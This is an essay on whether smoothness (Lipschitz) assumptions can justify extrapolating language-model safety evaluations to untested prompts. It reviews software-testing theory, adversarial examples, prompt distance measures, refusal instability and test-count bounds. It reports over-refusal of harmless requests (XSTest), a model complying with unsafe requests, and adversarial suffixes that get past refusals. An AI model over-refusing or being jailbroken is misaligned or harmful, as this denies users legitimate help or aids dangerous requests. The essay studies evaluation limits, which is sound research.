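# Can smoothness assumptions justify extrapolating behavioural evaluations of language models?

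## What a passed test says about prompts nobody tried

A language model is a program that takes one text, the prompt, and produces another, the response. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, and repeats until the response is complete. Mathematically, the model is a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over responses. The same prompt always gives the same distribution, but two responses drawn from it may differ.

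A behavioural evaluation runs a model on chosen prompts and checks only its responses against a requirement, such as that the model must not explain how to make a nerve agent. For each prompt x, the evaluator wants to know the failure probability p(x), the chance that a sampled response breaks the requirement, but cannot observe it directly. A model with p(x) = 0.01 passes a single test at x 99 times in 100, so one pass leaves some doubt even about x. Sampling more responses at x reduces that doubt but gives no information about prompts the evaluator never ran.

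Nearly all the prompts a widely used model receives are absent from its evaluations. Suppose an evaluation has 5,000 prompts. By mid-2025, OpenAI's chat service ChatGPT was receiving over 2.5 billion prompts a day, a figure that OpenAI confirmed and TechRound reported. That is half a million daily prompts for each test prompt. The service has grown since. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) puts its active users at 1.2 billion, and according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use it for a broader range of tasks over time. Many of their prompts will be near-copies of tested ones, but someone has to establish that they are similar enough before the test result can be extended to them.

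In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan points out that real conditions vary too much for evaluators to test everything, and that users regularly find untested prompts that make models misbehave. Chan suggests giving a developer one set of results and asking them to predict another. A developer whose yes-or-no predictions are right only about 50 per cent of the time has a poor grasp of how the model generalises. This would be a useful measure of whether people can extrapolate, but it wouldn't explain why extrapolation should work. Smoothness might explain it, because if similar prompts get similar behaviour, a pass on one prompt is some evidence of how the model would behave on similar ones.

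### Why a bridge needs only a few tests

Engineers use this kind of reasoning all the time. If a bridge sags 4 millimetres under 10 tonnes and 8 millimetres under 20, they expect it to sag about 6 under 15 without testing that load. They need physics to justify this, because infinitely many curves pass through any two points, including some in which the bridge collapses at 15 tonnes. Steel stretches in proportion to load as long as the load is moderate, and the tests mainly confirm that the bridge is in that range. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues more generally that the continuity of physical phenomena lets engineers infer widely from a few sample points, while limited testing of software can rarely support such broad inferences.

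The computer scientist David Parnas made the classic argument about software when he resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. He attached eight short essays on why nobody would be able to trust the programme's software. The first, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), describes how engineers come to trust a product. Continuous functions describe an analogue system, so small changes in input always cause correspondingly small changes in output, and the system can hold "no hidden surprises". The engineer keeps each component within its operating range, tests that it stays there, and relies on the mathematics for everything else. That mathematics doesn't apply to a digital system with few states, but the engineer can test every state. Computer hardware has too many states for that, but it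 consists of many copies of small circuits, and the engineer can test each small circuit exhaustively.

Software has the enormous number of states but not the repetition, and its functions are not continuous, so none of these methods works. Parnas did not expect technical progress to remove this difference.

Dijkstra (1988) went further in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, arguing that computing has no meaningful measure of distance under which small changes have small effects, and never will. Someone who wants to know whether a hammer suits a range of nails tries the smallest and the largest and trusts it for everything in between. He considered this habit dangerous with programs, because changing a single bit can have drastic consequences.

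### Continuity is not enough

"Correspondingly small" is a stronger condition than continuity. A function is *continuous* if you can keep the change in output as small as you like by making the change in input small enough. With f(x) = 3x, for example, keeping x within 0.01 of 2 keeps the output within 0.03 of 6.

That definition doesn't specify how small the change in input must be. For example, if inputs lie on a scale from 0 to 1, the failure probability could be zero everywhere except in a spike one millionth wide, where it climbs to 1 and falls back. This function would be continuous, but a thousand evenly spaced tests would miss the spike unless one happened to land on it.

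To rule out the spike, the tester needs a limit on steepness. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the smallest number L such that outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between inputs. If L is 0.02 per changed word and the failure probability at a tested prompt is 0.01, then at an untested prompt three words away it is at most 0.07.

The software-testing researcher Dick Hamlet made this correction in *Continuity in Software Systems* (2002). His first example is a lever that holds until the stress on it reaches a failure limit. The tester samples the forces densely enough for continuity to cover the space between samples, but a safety factor also needs something like a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the stress can change with the force. With such a condition, good behaviour at test points a fixed distance apart guarantees correct behaviour everywhere between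 them. The required spacing depends on the Lipschitz constant, and the number of tests can become enormous.

Hamlet also defined a property that comes very close to what an evaluator of language models wants. A program is *failure continuous* at an input if correctness there guarantees correctness at every input within some distance b. The property is useful only if b is known. The example is a deliberately silly program that prints 1 for every input, when the specification asks for the sine of the input to within 5 per cent. The program is correct at the top of the sine curve, near 1.57, and stays correct from about 1.3 to about 1.9, but it soon fails outside that range. Someone who tested it at 1.57 would be right to trust it on nearby inputs but badly wrong to conclude that it computes sines.

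### Many programs are continuous after all

Ordinary software is less prone to sudden jumps in output than Parnas thought, according to *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012). The usual suspected cause is the conditional branch, an instruction of the form "if B, do this, otherwise do that", because a tiny change in input can change whether B is true and send the program down a different path. But a branch causes no large jump if both paths give nearly the same result at the point where B changes. For example, a program that computes the absolute value of x returns x on one side of zero and −x on the other, and the two agree at zero.

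Sorting works the same way. Every standard sorting algorithm is full of branches, yet if each number in a list changes by at most 1, each entry in the sorted list also changes by at most 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Chaudhuri and colleagues built a largely automatic method for proving such facts about programs. They also argued that random tests are more likely to cover what a robust program does, because it has no isolated peaks, which are inputs where the output differs sharply from the outputs for nearby inputs.

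Their shortest-path example shows that a program can be smooth in one output and have no Lipschitz constant in another. On a road map with N roads, changing every length by at most one metre changes the shortest distance between two towns by at most N metres. But the shortest *route* can change completely, because two very different routes may differ in length by only a metre. Calling a program smooth therefore means very little without saying which output is meant, and the same is true of a language model.

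There are two reasons not to assume that this good news applies to language models. The first is that the smoothness of ordinary programs seems to come from the people who write them. *Proving Programs Continuous*, a commentary that accompanied the paper, describes a square-root function that gives the right answer for 10, 100 and 1,000. The function could in principle do anything at 500, but it will probably be right, because programmers prefer abstractions they can reason about and so "naturally strive toward continuity". This plausibly explains why coarse testing often works. But training, rather than a programmer, produced the rules that determine what a language model refuses, so any argument for their smoothness has to rest on the training or the design of the network.

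The other reason is that prompts are discrete. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that a program is always trivially continuous in a whole-number input, because the only arbitrarily small change to a whole number is no change at all. The same is true of text if we measure the distance between two prompts by edit distance, the number of characters or tokens one must change, insert or delete to turn one into the other. Two different prompts are then at least 1 apart, so every language model is continuous, however erratic its behaviour.

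Every language model has a Lipschitz constant on this scale. Failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so two of them never differ by more than 1, and the constant for p can't exceed 1 per edit. But a constant of 1 allows the failure probability to go from 0 to 1 when someone adds a comma. Proving that a constant exists therefore doesn't justify extrapolation unless the constant is also shown to be small.

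Hamlet listed compilers and other "character-based processors" among the programs whose task is itself discontinuous. A language model also takes characters as input, but it turns each token into a list of real numbers and passes these through layers of mostly smooth arithmetic, so it isn't obvious whether to class it with the continuous programs or the discontinuous ones.

### How the question reached neural networks

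Researchers first met the problem in networks that classify images. The main result of *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was that for deep networks "the smoothness assumption that underlies many kernel methods does not hold". Kernel methods, like many other older learning methods, judge a new input by its similarity to the training examples, and they assume that inputs very close together should get similar outputs. The paper spells out the version that people took for granted in image networks, which is that the network gives every image within a small enough radius of a training image a high probability of the correct class. This seemed safe because a change too small to see does not turn a picture of a car into a picture of something else.

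The researchers started from an image that the network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so they used a standard optimisation routine that balances the size of the change against the network's error. For every network and image they tried, they found a misclassified version that a person could hardly tell from the original.

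The researchers trained a small network on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It made no errors on its training images, even after they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel. But when they searched for the most damaging change to each image, an average change of only 0.058 made the network misclassify all of them.

Both results are correct, but they support different kinds of claim. A *worst-case claim* covers every input in a region, such as "no prompt within two changed words of this one has a failure probability above 0.01." An *average-case claim* is about the failure rate over a stated distribution, such as "of the prompts customers send this month, at most 1 in 1,000 gets a failing response." A single counterexample refutes a worst-case claim but not an average-case one. A tester who had only added noise to the digits would have had good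 evidence for an average-case claim, but would have been wrong about every image in the set if they had claimed that no change of that size could make the network misclassify a digit. Researchers later ran the same kind of search on language models and found adversarial suffixes, strings that make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

Many of the failures carry over to a network trained on different data, so bad luck in one training run does not explain them. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data, found changes that made the first misclassify images, and scaled those changes up to a size of 0.1. The second network misclassified 43 per cent of the altered images, against 2.7 per cent with random noise of the same size. They tentatively suggested that the bad inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never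 contains one, but dense enough that one lies near virtually every test case. They did not know how often such inputs occur.

The abstract of the paper by Szegedy and colleagues calls the learned functions "fairly discontinuous", which is wrong if taken literally. Later in the paper they bound the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, and all eight bounds are finite, between 2.75 and 11, so the function is continuous. But the bounds multiply to roughly 790,000, even before counting the layers that rescale the signal, which allows the output to move hundreds of thousands of times as far as the input. That is an upper limit, and the true constant may be far lower. Szegedy and colleagues note that a small bound would prove there are no damaging inputs, but a large one doesn't prove that they exist.

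A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause was the networks' largely linear nature rather than extreme nonlinearity. The sum of the 784 pixels in a digit image, for example, is a linear function. Raising every pixel by 0.058, which is barely visible, raises the sum by about 45 because all the changes add up, whereas random noise would mostly cancel out. A function can therefore be smooth in the textbook sense and still change a lot when each input is changed slightly in the right direction. The earlier digit experiments lend this account some support, because purely linear classifiers failed in them too. One failed at an average change of 0.062, about the same as the networks with two hidden layers, though two others, which the researchers had trained with a stronger penalty on large weights, did not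 fail until 0.1 and 0.14.

A small change is easier to define for images than for prompts. Pixel intensities have a natural scale, and anyone can see when two pictures show the same digit. Adding "not" to an instruction is about the smallest edit possible in English, but it can reverse the instruction's meaning.

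## Choosing a distance between prompts and a score for behaviour

For the failure probability p, the Lipschitz condition is |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y), where d is the distance between the prompts x and y. The evaluator has to choose d, the requirement behind p, and a way of checking that requirement. The same model can have a Lipschitz constant L near zero under one set of choices and no finite constant under another, so calling it smooth is meaningless until these choices are fixed.

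### Why some smooth curve always fits

In one sense all software is smooth. Demillo and Lipton (1991), in *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions*, proved that for any program that can be described as a machine stepping between discrete states, some smooth function on the real numbers agrees with the program on every legal state and has exactly the same complexity. They suggested that software engineers could, in principle, use the classical mathematics of continuous functions, which Parnas had thought useless to them.

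If we set complexity aside, a smooth function is easy to construct. We can put the prompts on a line at 1, 2, 3 and so on, and over each one draw a smooth bump whose height is the failure probability there, narrow enough to fall back to zero before the next prompt. The resulting curve is smooth everywhere and correct at every prompt, whatever the failure probabilities are. The same construction works with sentence embeddings, the vectors that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar meanings lie close together. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so if they all have different vectors, there is a smallest gap between vectors, and we can make the bumps narrow enough to fit inside it.

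So "the failure probability is a smooth function of the embedding" is true even of a model that fails on a randomly chosen half of all prompts. But the function must be steep wherever nearby prompts have very different failure probabilities. If p is 0 at one prompt and 1 at another 0.01 away, the slope must reach at least 100 somewhere between them, which a small Lipschitz constant would rule out.

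### Four distances on the same sentences

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives an example that shows clearly how the candidate distances differ. It starts with the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", which a user might ask a model to check. The first two rows of the table are Cao's paraphrase and negation of this sentence. The third row, a plain one-word swap, is added here and has no measured similarity.

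| Compared with the starting sentence | Word substitutions | Word edits | Cosine similarity in nine embedding models | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity | impossible, one word longer | 3 | 0.82 to 0.95 | nearly the same (people: 0.96 out of 1) |
| Polar bear DNA may not help fight obesity | impossible, one word longer | 1 | 0.93 to 0.97 | opposite |
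| Polar bear DNA may help cause obesity | 1 | 1 | – | opposite |

The simplest distance counts *token substitutions*. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines it as the smallest number of token substitutions that turns one text into the other. It is easy to compute, and a tester can list every prompt within one or two substitutions of a given one. But it can't compare texts of different lengths, which rules out most real rewordings, and it counts replacing "fight" with "cause" the same as replacing a word with its synonym.

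Some researchers allow only substitutions meant to preserve meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) checked two programs that swap words this way to fool a text classifier. People rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved meaning. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, both significantly below the 4 the paper proposed as a minimum.

*Edit distance* also allows insertions and deletions, so it can compare any two texts, and researchers can prove bounds on the edit sensitivity of some text classifiers. But in the table, the negation is one edit away and the paraphrase is three, which is the wrong order. Pasting a thousand-word article under a question moves the prompt a thousand edits, perhaps without changing what the user wants. A constant per word also can't be read as a constant per character, because inserting "not" adds one word but four characters, counting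 the space.

Embeddings should do better because they are trained to reflect meaning. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. But in Cao's example, eight of the nine embedding models put the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave a tie.

The polar bear example is worse than average. Cao repeated the comparison on a large collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated between 0.8 and 1, the embeddings put the paraphrase closer than the negation 77 per cent of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, meaning roughly that the sentences agreed but some important information differed, the negation was closer 52 per cent of the time. So these embeddings put a negated sentence about as close to the original as a loose paraphrase. That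 may be fine for a search engine, but it is a serious fault when extending a safety result from one instruction to another.

Cosine similarity can almost completely miss a reversal of meaning in a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compared two long sentences about scholarship grants that differed only in "may be available" and "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. Many prompts to language models are far longer than a sentence, so the measure could easily miss a small but decisive word.

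Embedding models also use different scales. In Cao's tests, pairs that people rated almost wholly dissimilar scored between 0.2 and 0.8 with most models, but between 0.6 and 1 with one family of them. A rule like "treat prompts above 0.8 as neighbours" therefore needs to specify the embedding model. Another problem is that people often use one minus the cosine as a distance, but the distance between two prompts can then exceed the sum of the steps between them. Turning a vector by 10 degrees gives a distance of 0.015, but turning it another 10 degrees in the same direction puts it 0.060 from where it started, twice the sum of the two steps. An argument that goes from a tested prompt to an untested one through prompts in between should use the angle itself.

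Cao found that giving more weight to the dimensions that separate negations from paraphrases helped significantly, without retraining the embedding model. An evaluator could do something similar for the distinctions that matter to a particular requirement, but would need to know those distinctions in advance.

The remaining option is to ask people or a language model whether two prompts mean the same thing. This can work well for short questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) had annotators judge whether the questions in about 1,250 pairs could be swapped without changing the answer. The annotators agreed with an automatic procedure on 92.4 per cent of pairs from a set of school mathematics problems and 98.0 per cent from a set of questions about common misconceptions. Agreement may be harder to get for other kinds of rewording. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), annotators disagreed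 about which paraphrases were acceptable, particularly when the change was a synonym. Most disagreements were about whether the new wording sounded natural.

Distances that are easier to compute only partly substitute for this judgement. *perturber* (2026) used a large language model to judge whether the original and altered texts in 313 pairs had the same meaning. The verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.57 with cosine similarity, where 1 would mean the same ordering, and −0.37 with edit distance. The paper describes edit distance and the verdicts as nearly independent, which seems too strong, but edit distance is clearly the poorer guide to meaning.

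Defining distance by sameness of meaning also has a mathematical drawback. If two equivalent prompts are at distance 0, the Lipschitz inequality requires their failure probabilities to be exactly equal, however large L is. If even one equivalent pair has failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the model has no Lipschitz constant, and rewording does change behaviour in experiments. An evaluator can avoid this problem by adding a fixed allowance c for wording, so that the claim becomes |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y) + c. They then have to measure c, and if c is larger than the failure probability they can tolerate, a pass on one wording doesn't guarantee a pass on another.

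Which of the four distances to use depends on the purpose. Edit distance suits claims about typing errors, and judged meaning suits claims about users who ask for the same thing in their own words. Embeddings are the practical choice for sorting millions of prompts, provided someone checks the neighbours for reversals.

### The correct response can change abruptly

A better distance won't remove all the jumps, because some of them are correct. In *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless requests, such as how to gut a fish or build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones. They then made minimal edits to create 200 requests that a model should refuse in most applications. For example, they changed "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, to "kill a person".

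That change takes two word edits. A good model's probability of helping should fall from about 1 to about 0 over those edits, so the Lipschitz constant of *helping* has to be at least about 0.5 per word edit. The constant is zero only if a model helps equally often with every prompt, for instance always or never.

The models that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2023 are long out of date, but they show the two ways in which behaviour can be too smooth. Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38 per cent of the harmless requests and partly refused another 21.6 per cent. The researchers attributed this to oversensitivity to particular words, which made the model treat harmless requests like similarly worded unsafe ones. The original Mistral 7B model fully or partly refused only 4 of the 250 harmless requests, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 was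 the best of the three, and its behaviour changed most sharply between the two sets. It fully refused 6.4 per cent of the harmless requests and all but one of the unsafe ones.

Some evidence suggests that models make such mistakes because they represent the requests alike. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared three models' internal vectors for different prompts. Harmless prompts that a model wrongly refused were closer to malicious prompts than ordinary harmless prompts were. An evaluator might measure the distance between prompts using the model's own vectors, and behaviour might well look smoother by that measure. But the reasoning would be partly circular. Two prompts would count as close because the model processes them alike, even when it ought to tell them apart.

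An evaluator needs the probability of failing the requirement to vary slowly across prompts. Suppose the requirement is to help with harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. A model that responds correctly to the prompts about the Python process and the person has a failure probability near 0 on both, although it helps with the first and refuses the second. A model that helps with everything has a failure probability of 0 on the first and 1 on the second, because its response stays the same when the correct response changes.

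Failure depends on both what the model does and what it ought to do. Either can change abruptly between similar prompts, and failure stays low across such a boundary only if both change in the same place. The choice of distance does not ensure that they do. A more modest claim would cover only prompts that call for the same treatment, such as requests for help with killing someone, which the model should refuse. This is more plausible, but someone still has to decide which treatment each untested prompt calls for. If the requirement covers only harmful help, a model passes on every harmless prompt just by answering it, and these passes are almost no evidence of how it would respond to a dangerous request that differs by only two words.

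Models can also miss a one-word change that alters the task. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) had six models solve edited versions of 50 exercises from the programming site LeetCode. They ran the resulting code against the tests for the *original* exercises, so when an edit changed the task, correct code should usually have failed. In one set of edits, they swapped a decisive word at each step, such as "max" for "min". Only 54 per cent of the answers failed the original tests, and the rest still solved the original exercise. The share that adapted to the edits is probably lower, since the models also failed 8 to 15 per cent of the unedited exercises.

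Ismailov and Asanova also deleted more and more of the description, and about 85 per cent of the answers still passed. They say 90 per cent of the prompt was gone by then, but the method they describe, deleting a tenth of the *remaining* tokens at each of up to ten steps, would leave about a third. Either way, the models relied heavily on what was left, especially the name of the function they had to write. When a neutral name replaced it, the median pass rate at the end of the deletions fell to 65 per cent.

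A score based on how much the code changed would make the models look smooth in both experiments. That stability is useful if part of a prompt is lost, but harmful if the user has asked for the minimum. Measuring changes in the response text would be no better. When a third set of edits replaced ordinary nouns with obscure technical terms, the models' written explanations often changed by a cosine distance of 0.30 or more, but more than half of those explanations came with code that still passed the original tests.

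### One verdict or a failure probability

Even with a fixed requirement, the evaluator can score a prompt by the verdict on one response or by the failure probability, p, over many. A single verdict is either 0 or 1, and it can vary between runs of the same prompt. If p is 0.1, two runs give different verdicts 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). An evaluator who runs two neighbouring prompts once each could easily mistake this random variation for a sharp change in behaviour between them.

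In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often verdicts change when a model answers the same request repeatedly. Four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each, answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, once for every combination of five random seeds and four values of *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests got more than one label, with an average of 24.9 per cent. Some of this variation came from the partial-help label. Counting partial help as compliance lowered the average to 17.8 per cent, and counting it as refusal lowered it to 11.4 per cent.

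For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run disagreed with the majority of the 20 runs on about 7.5 per cent of requests (Larsen's discussion gives 7.6). Those 20 runs used different temperatures, which an ordinary evaluation wouldn't mix. Compared with the majority of five runs at the same temperature, a single run disagreed on 1.3 per cent of requests at temperature 0 and 9.7 per cent at temperature 1. Instability also varied greatly by topic. No label covered at least 16 of the 20 runs for 89 per cent of the requests that seemed to involve copyrighted text, but all 15 requests about self-harm had a label that did.

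The majority label isn't a good score for safety, though. It turns a failure probability of 0.49 into a pass and 0.51 into a failure, which creates a new jump, and it counts a prompt that fails three times in ten as a pass. Using the failure probability itself as the score avoids both problems.

Repeated runs are still needed at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated runs at this setting and found that only 12 to 58 per cent of responses were identical. Requests that a computer processes together can affect how its arithmetic is rounded, and one changed token can change the rest of the response. However, the refusal verdict changed in only 1.0 to 4.3 per cent of cases, so most of the differences in text didn't affect it.

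The judge also adds noise. Larsen looked at requests to which a model had given exactly the same response five times at temperature 0. The judge still gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 such requests with Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 1 of 643 with Llama. An estimate of p always includes some of this noise, so an evaluator who ignores it will overestimate how much the model's behaviour varies.

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. If a prompt has failure probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. When p is 0.01, that chance is 95 per cent for five runs and still 22 per cent for 150.

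*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared five runs per prompt with a separate set of 150 runs per prompt on 5,694 safety prompts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the overall rate of unsafe responses was 7.50 per cent with five runs and 7.54 per cent with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate for this set of prompts, but far too few to show which individual prompts were safe.

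Closeness in an embedding is still informative about failure, even though embeddings handle negation badly. In the same study, Broadwater and Broadwater took the prompts that had passed all five runs and picked out the tenth whose embeddings were most similar to those of known failures. These later failed 2.4 times as often as the average for Qwen, and 1.7 times as often for a second model, Gemma 3n. This falls far short of a bound, and many of the hidden failures were outside that tenth.

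Measuring a rate of change takes many more runs than finding a failure. Suppose p is about 0.1 at two neighbouring prompts and an evaluator wants to know whether they differ by 0.02. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.01 would take about 1,800 runs of each prompt. Estimates of a Lipschitz constant from a handful of runs per prompt will mostly reflect chance.

The definition of failure can matter as much as the number of runs, so each definition needs its own Lipschitz constant. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 prompts 100 times each at temperature 0. When only harmful responses counted as failures, Gemma 3n failed 5.4 per cent of the time and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B failed 1.3 per cent, a ratio of about 4. When inadequate refusals also counted, the rates were 19.5 and 1.7 per cent,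 a ratio of 11. When incoherent text counted as well, Gemma's rate stayed at 19.5 per cent but GPT-OSS's rose to 7.8 per cent, and the ratio fell to 2.5.

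## How many tests a known smoothness constant would require

Suppose an evaluator has chosen a distance d and a requirement, and knows that the failure probability p has Lipschitz constant L. Testing one prompt then supports a definite conclusion about its neighbours, and testing enough prompts supports a conclusion about a whole region. The number of tests needed depends on the margin, on L and, most of all, on the number of dimensions in which prompts can vary.

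### How far one test reaches

Let T be the highest failure probability the evaluator will tolerate. If x is a tested prompt and y an untested one, the Lipschitz condition gives

p(y) ≤ p(x) + L × d(x, y).

The right-hand side is at most T as long as L × d(x, y) is at most the *margin*, m = T − p(x). Every prompt within a distance of m/L of x therefore meets the requirement. For example, if T is 0.1, p(x) is 0.04 and L is 0.02 per changed word, the margin is 0.06 and the test covers every prompt within three changed words. If p(x) is 0.09, the margin is 0.01, which is too small to cover even one changed word.

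*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses the same calculation to verify image classifiers. The margin is the gap between the network's highest and second-highest class scores. The radius is this gap divided by the sum of the two scores' Lipschitz constants, because one score can fall while the other rises. The method places a grid of test points over a region and surrounds each point with a small cell. If every point's radius reaches the corners of its cell, the network's classification can't change anywhere between the test points.

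### Filling a region

A region's *covering number* is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain it. To see how fast this number grows with dimension, suppose k numbers between 0 and 1 describe each prompt, so the prompts lie in a k-dimensional unit cube. Let the distance between two prompts be the largest difference in any one coordinate. A ball of radius 0.1 is then a cube with sides of 0.2.

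L = 1 would be very smooth, since the failure probability could climb from 0 to 1 only across the full width of the cube. If T is 0.1 and every test measures a failure probability of exactly 0, the margin is 0.1, and so is the radius. Each test then covers a small cube 0.2 wide, so covering the whole cube in k dimensions takes 5^k tests. That comes to 3,125 tests in five dimensions, about 9.8 million in ten, and about 3.7 × 10^19 in 28, which is as many prompts as ChatGPT would receive in about 40 million years at its mid-2025 rate.

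The number of tests also depends heavily on L. If L were 0.2, a single test at the centre would cover the cube in any number of dimensions, whereas an L of 2 would require 10^k tests.

Choosing tests more cleverly can't bring the number required below the covering number. Suppose every test returns 0, but some prompt z is more than 0.1 away from all of them. The failure probability could then equal the distance to the nearest test. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, is 0 at every test, and exceeds 0.1 at z. It fits the results just as well as a function that is 0 everywhere, so the evaluator can't rule it out.

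Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, worked out how many evaluations it takes to find the maximum of a function with known L and certify it to within ε. Choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests when most of the function lies far below its maximum, because a low value rules out a large ball around the tested point. The worst case is a constant function. One evaluation finds its maximum, but certifying it takes about (L/ε)^k evaluations, because a "hidden bump" could be anywhere. A good model's failure probability is close to this worst case because it is near 0 almost everywhere. It also can't go below 0, so no test has a margin above T.

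Random testing runs into the same problem. If p is 0.2 at some prompt and L is 1, p must exceed 0.1 everywhere within 0.1 of that prompt, so smoothness forces failures to occupy a region around it. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) proved a general version of this for the disagreement between two functions, and showed that L has to grow as the region of disagreement shrinks. But in ten dimensions, the region in this example can be as little as one ten-millionth of the cube, or a thousandth of that if the prompt is in a corner, and a random test is very unlikely to land there.

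A stronger smoothness assumption, that the slope of p also changes slowly, would reduce the number of tests. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, a straight-line approximation around a test is accurate to within βr²/2 at distance r. A covering proof in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses this bound to make the balls larger. In the cube, an interior prompt with p = 0 must also have a slope of 0, since p can't go below 0. With β = 1, the radius is then about 0.45 and 2^k tests are enough, which is 1,024 in ten dimensions and 268 million in 28. The number of tests still grows exponentially with the dimension, and the evaluator must also know β.

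Measuring distance directly in word changes still requires an impractical number of tests. For prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, with L at 0.02 per substituted token, a test that measures 0 covers everything within five substitutions, which is about 5 × 10^27 prompts. There are about 10^94 possible prompts, so covering them all would take at least 2 × 10^66 tests. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but excluding them requires some way to describe the ones that remain.

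### Replacing the assumed zero

No finite number of runs can show that a failure probability p is exactly 0. If p is 0.05 or more, the chance of 60 clean runs is at most 0.95^60, or 4.6 per cent, so 60 clean runs support the claim that p is below about 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. Using this bound instead of 0 reduces the margin from 0.1 to 0.05, which halves the radius and raises the number of tests from 5^k to 10^k.

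| Dimensions | Prompts if p is known to be 0 | Prompts with 300 clean runs each | Prompts with 60 clean runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 7,776 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 60 million | 10 billion |
| 28 | 3.7 × 10^19 | 6.1 × 10^21 | 10^28 |

Running each prompt more times can reduce the total number of runs here. After 300 clean runs on a prompt, the evaluator can put p below about 0.01, and six small cubes along each edge are enough. In ten dimensions that takes 18 billion runs in total, compared with 600 billion at 60 runs per prompt. But the number of prompts can't fall below 5^k, however many times each one is run.

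The 95 per cent confidence applies to each prompt separately. If p were 0.05 at all 100,000 prompts in the five-dimensional case, about 4,600 of them would still produce 60 clean runs. To be 95 per cent confident about all 100,000 at once, the evaluator needs 283 clean runs on each. In 28 dimensions, each prompt needs 1,316. The runs per prompt therefore grow slowly with the number of dimensions, while the number of prompts grows exponentially.

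The table also assumes that no run fails. A model with p = 0.01 on every prompt is well within the tolerance of 0.1, but with 60 runs per prompt it would fail at least once on about 45 per cent of prompts. Those prompts would need more runs or closer neighbours.

### Partial coverage

Testers usually settle for partial coverage when full coverage would take this many tests. *ModelGuard* (2021), a tool for checking Lipschitz-continuous models, starts from a grid whose spacing depends on L and defines coverage as the share of grid points tested. Because the grid soon becomes "prohibitively large", the tool gives a probabilistic bound on coverage. Even if coverage were known to be exactly 90 per cent, the model could still fail in the untested tenth of the grid.

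Other researchers measure coverage inside the network. The simplest measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. The number of neurons is finite, so full coverage is conceivable. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tried a range of such measures on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The measures tracked the diversity of a test set fairly well, in 26 of 33 configurations by one definition and 30 by another. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with random noise. Using coverage to guide the search for new tests increased the number of adversarial inputs found by 3.35 or 4.56 per cent (the paper gives both figures).

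Neuron coverage is useful for spotting a narrow test set, but it can't replace the covering argument. A neuron that one prompt activates can combine with other neurons in many other ways, and a high coverage score doesn't limit p at an untested prompt.

### Why the tests can't reveal L

So far we have assumed that L is known, but Bachoc and colleagues remark that people rarely know it exactly in practical problems of this kind. An evaluator with thousands of results might try to calculate L by dividing the difference in failure probability between each pair of prompts by the distance between them, then taking the largest of these slopes. This gives only a lower bound, because L is the largest slope over all pairs of prompts, including untested ones.

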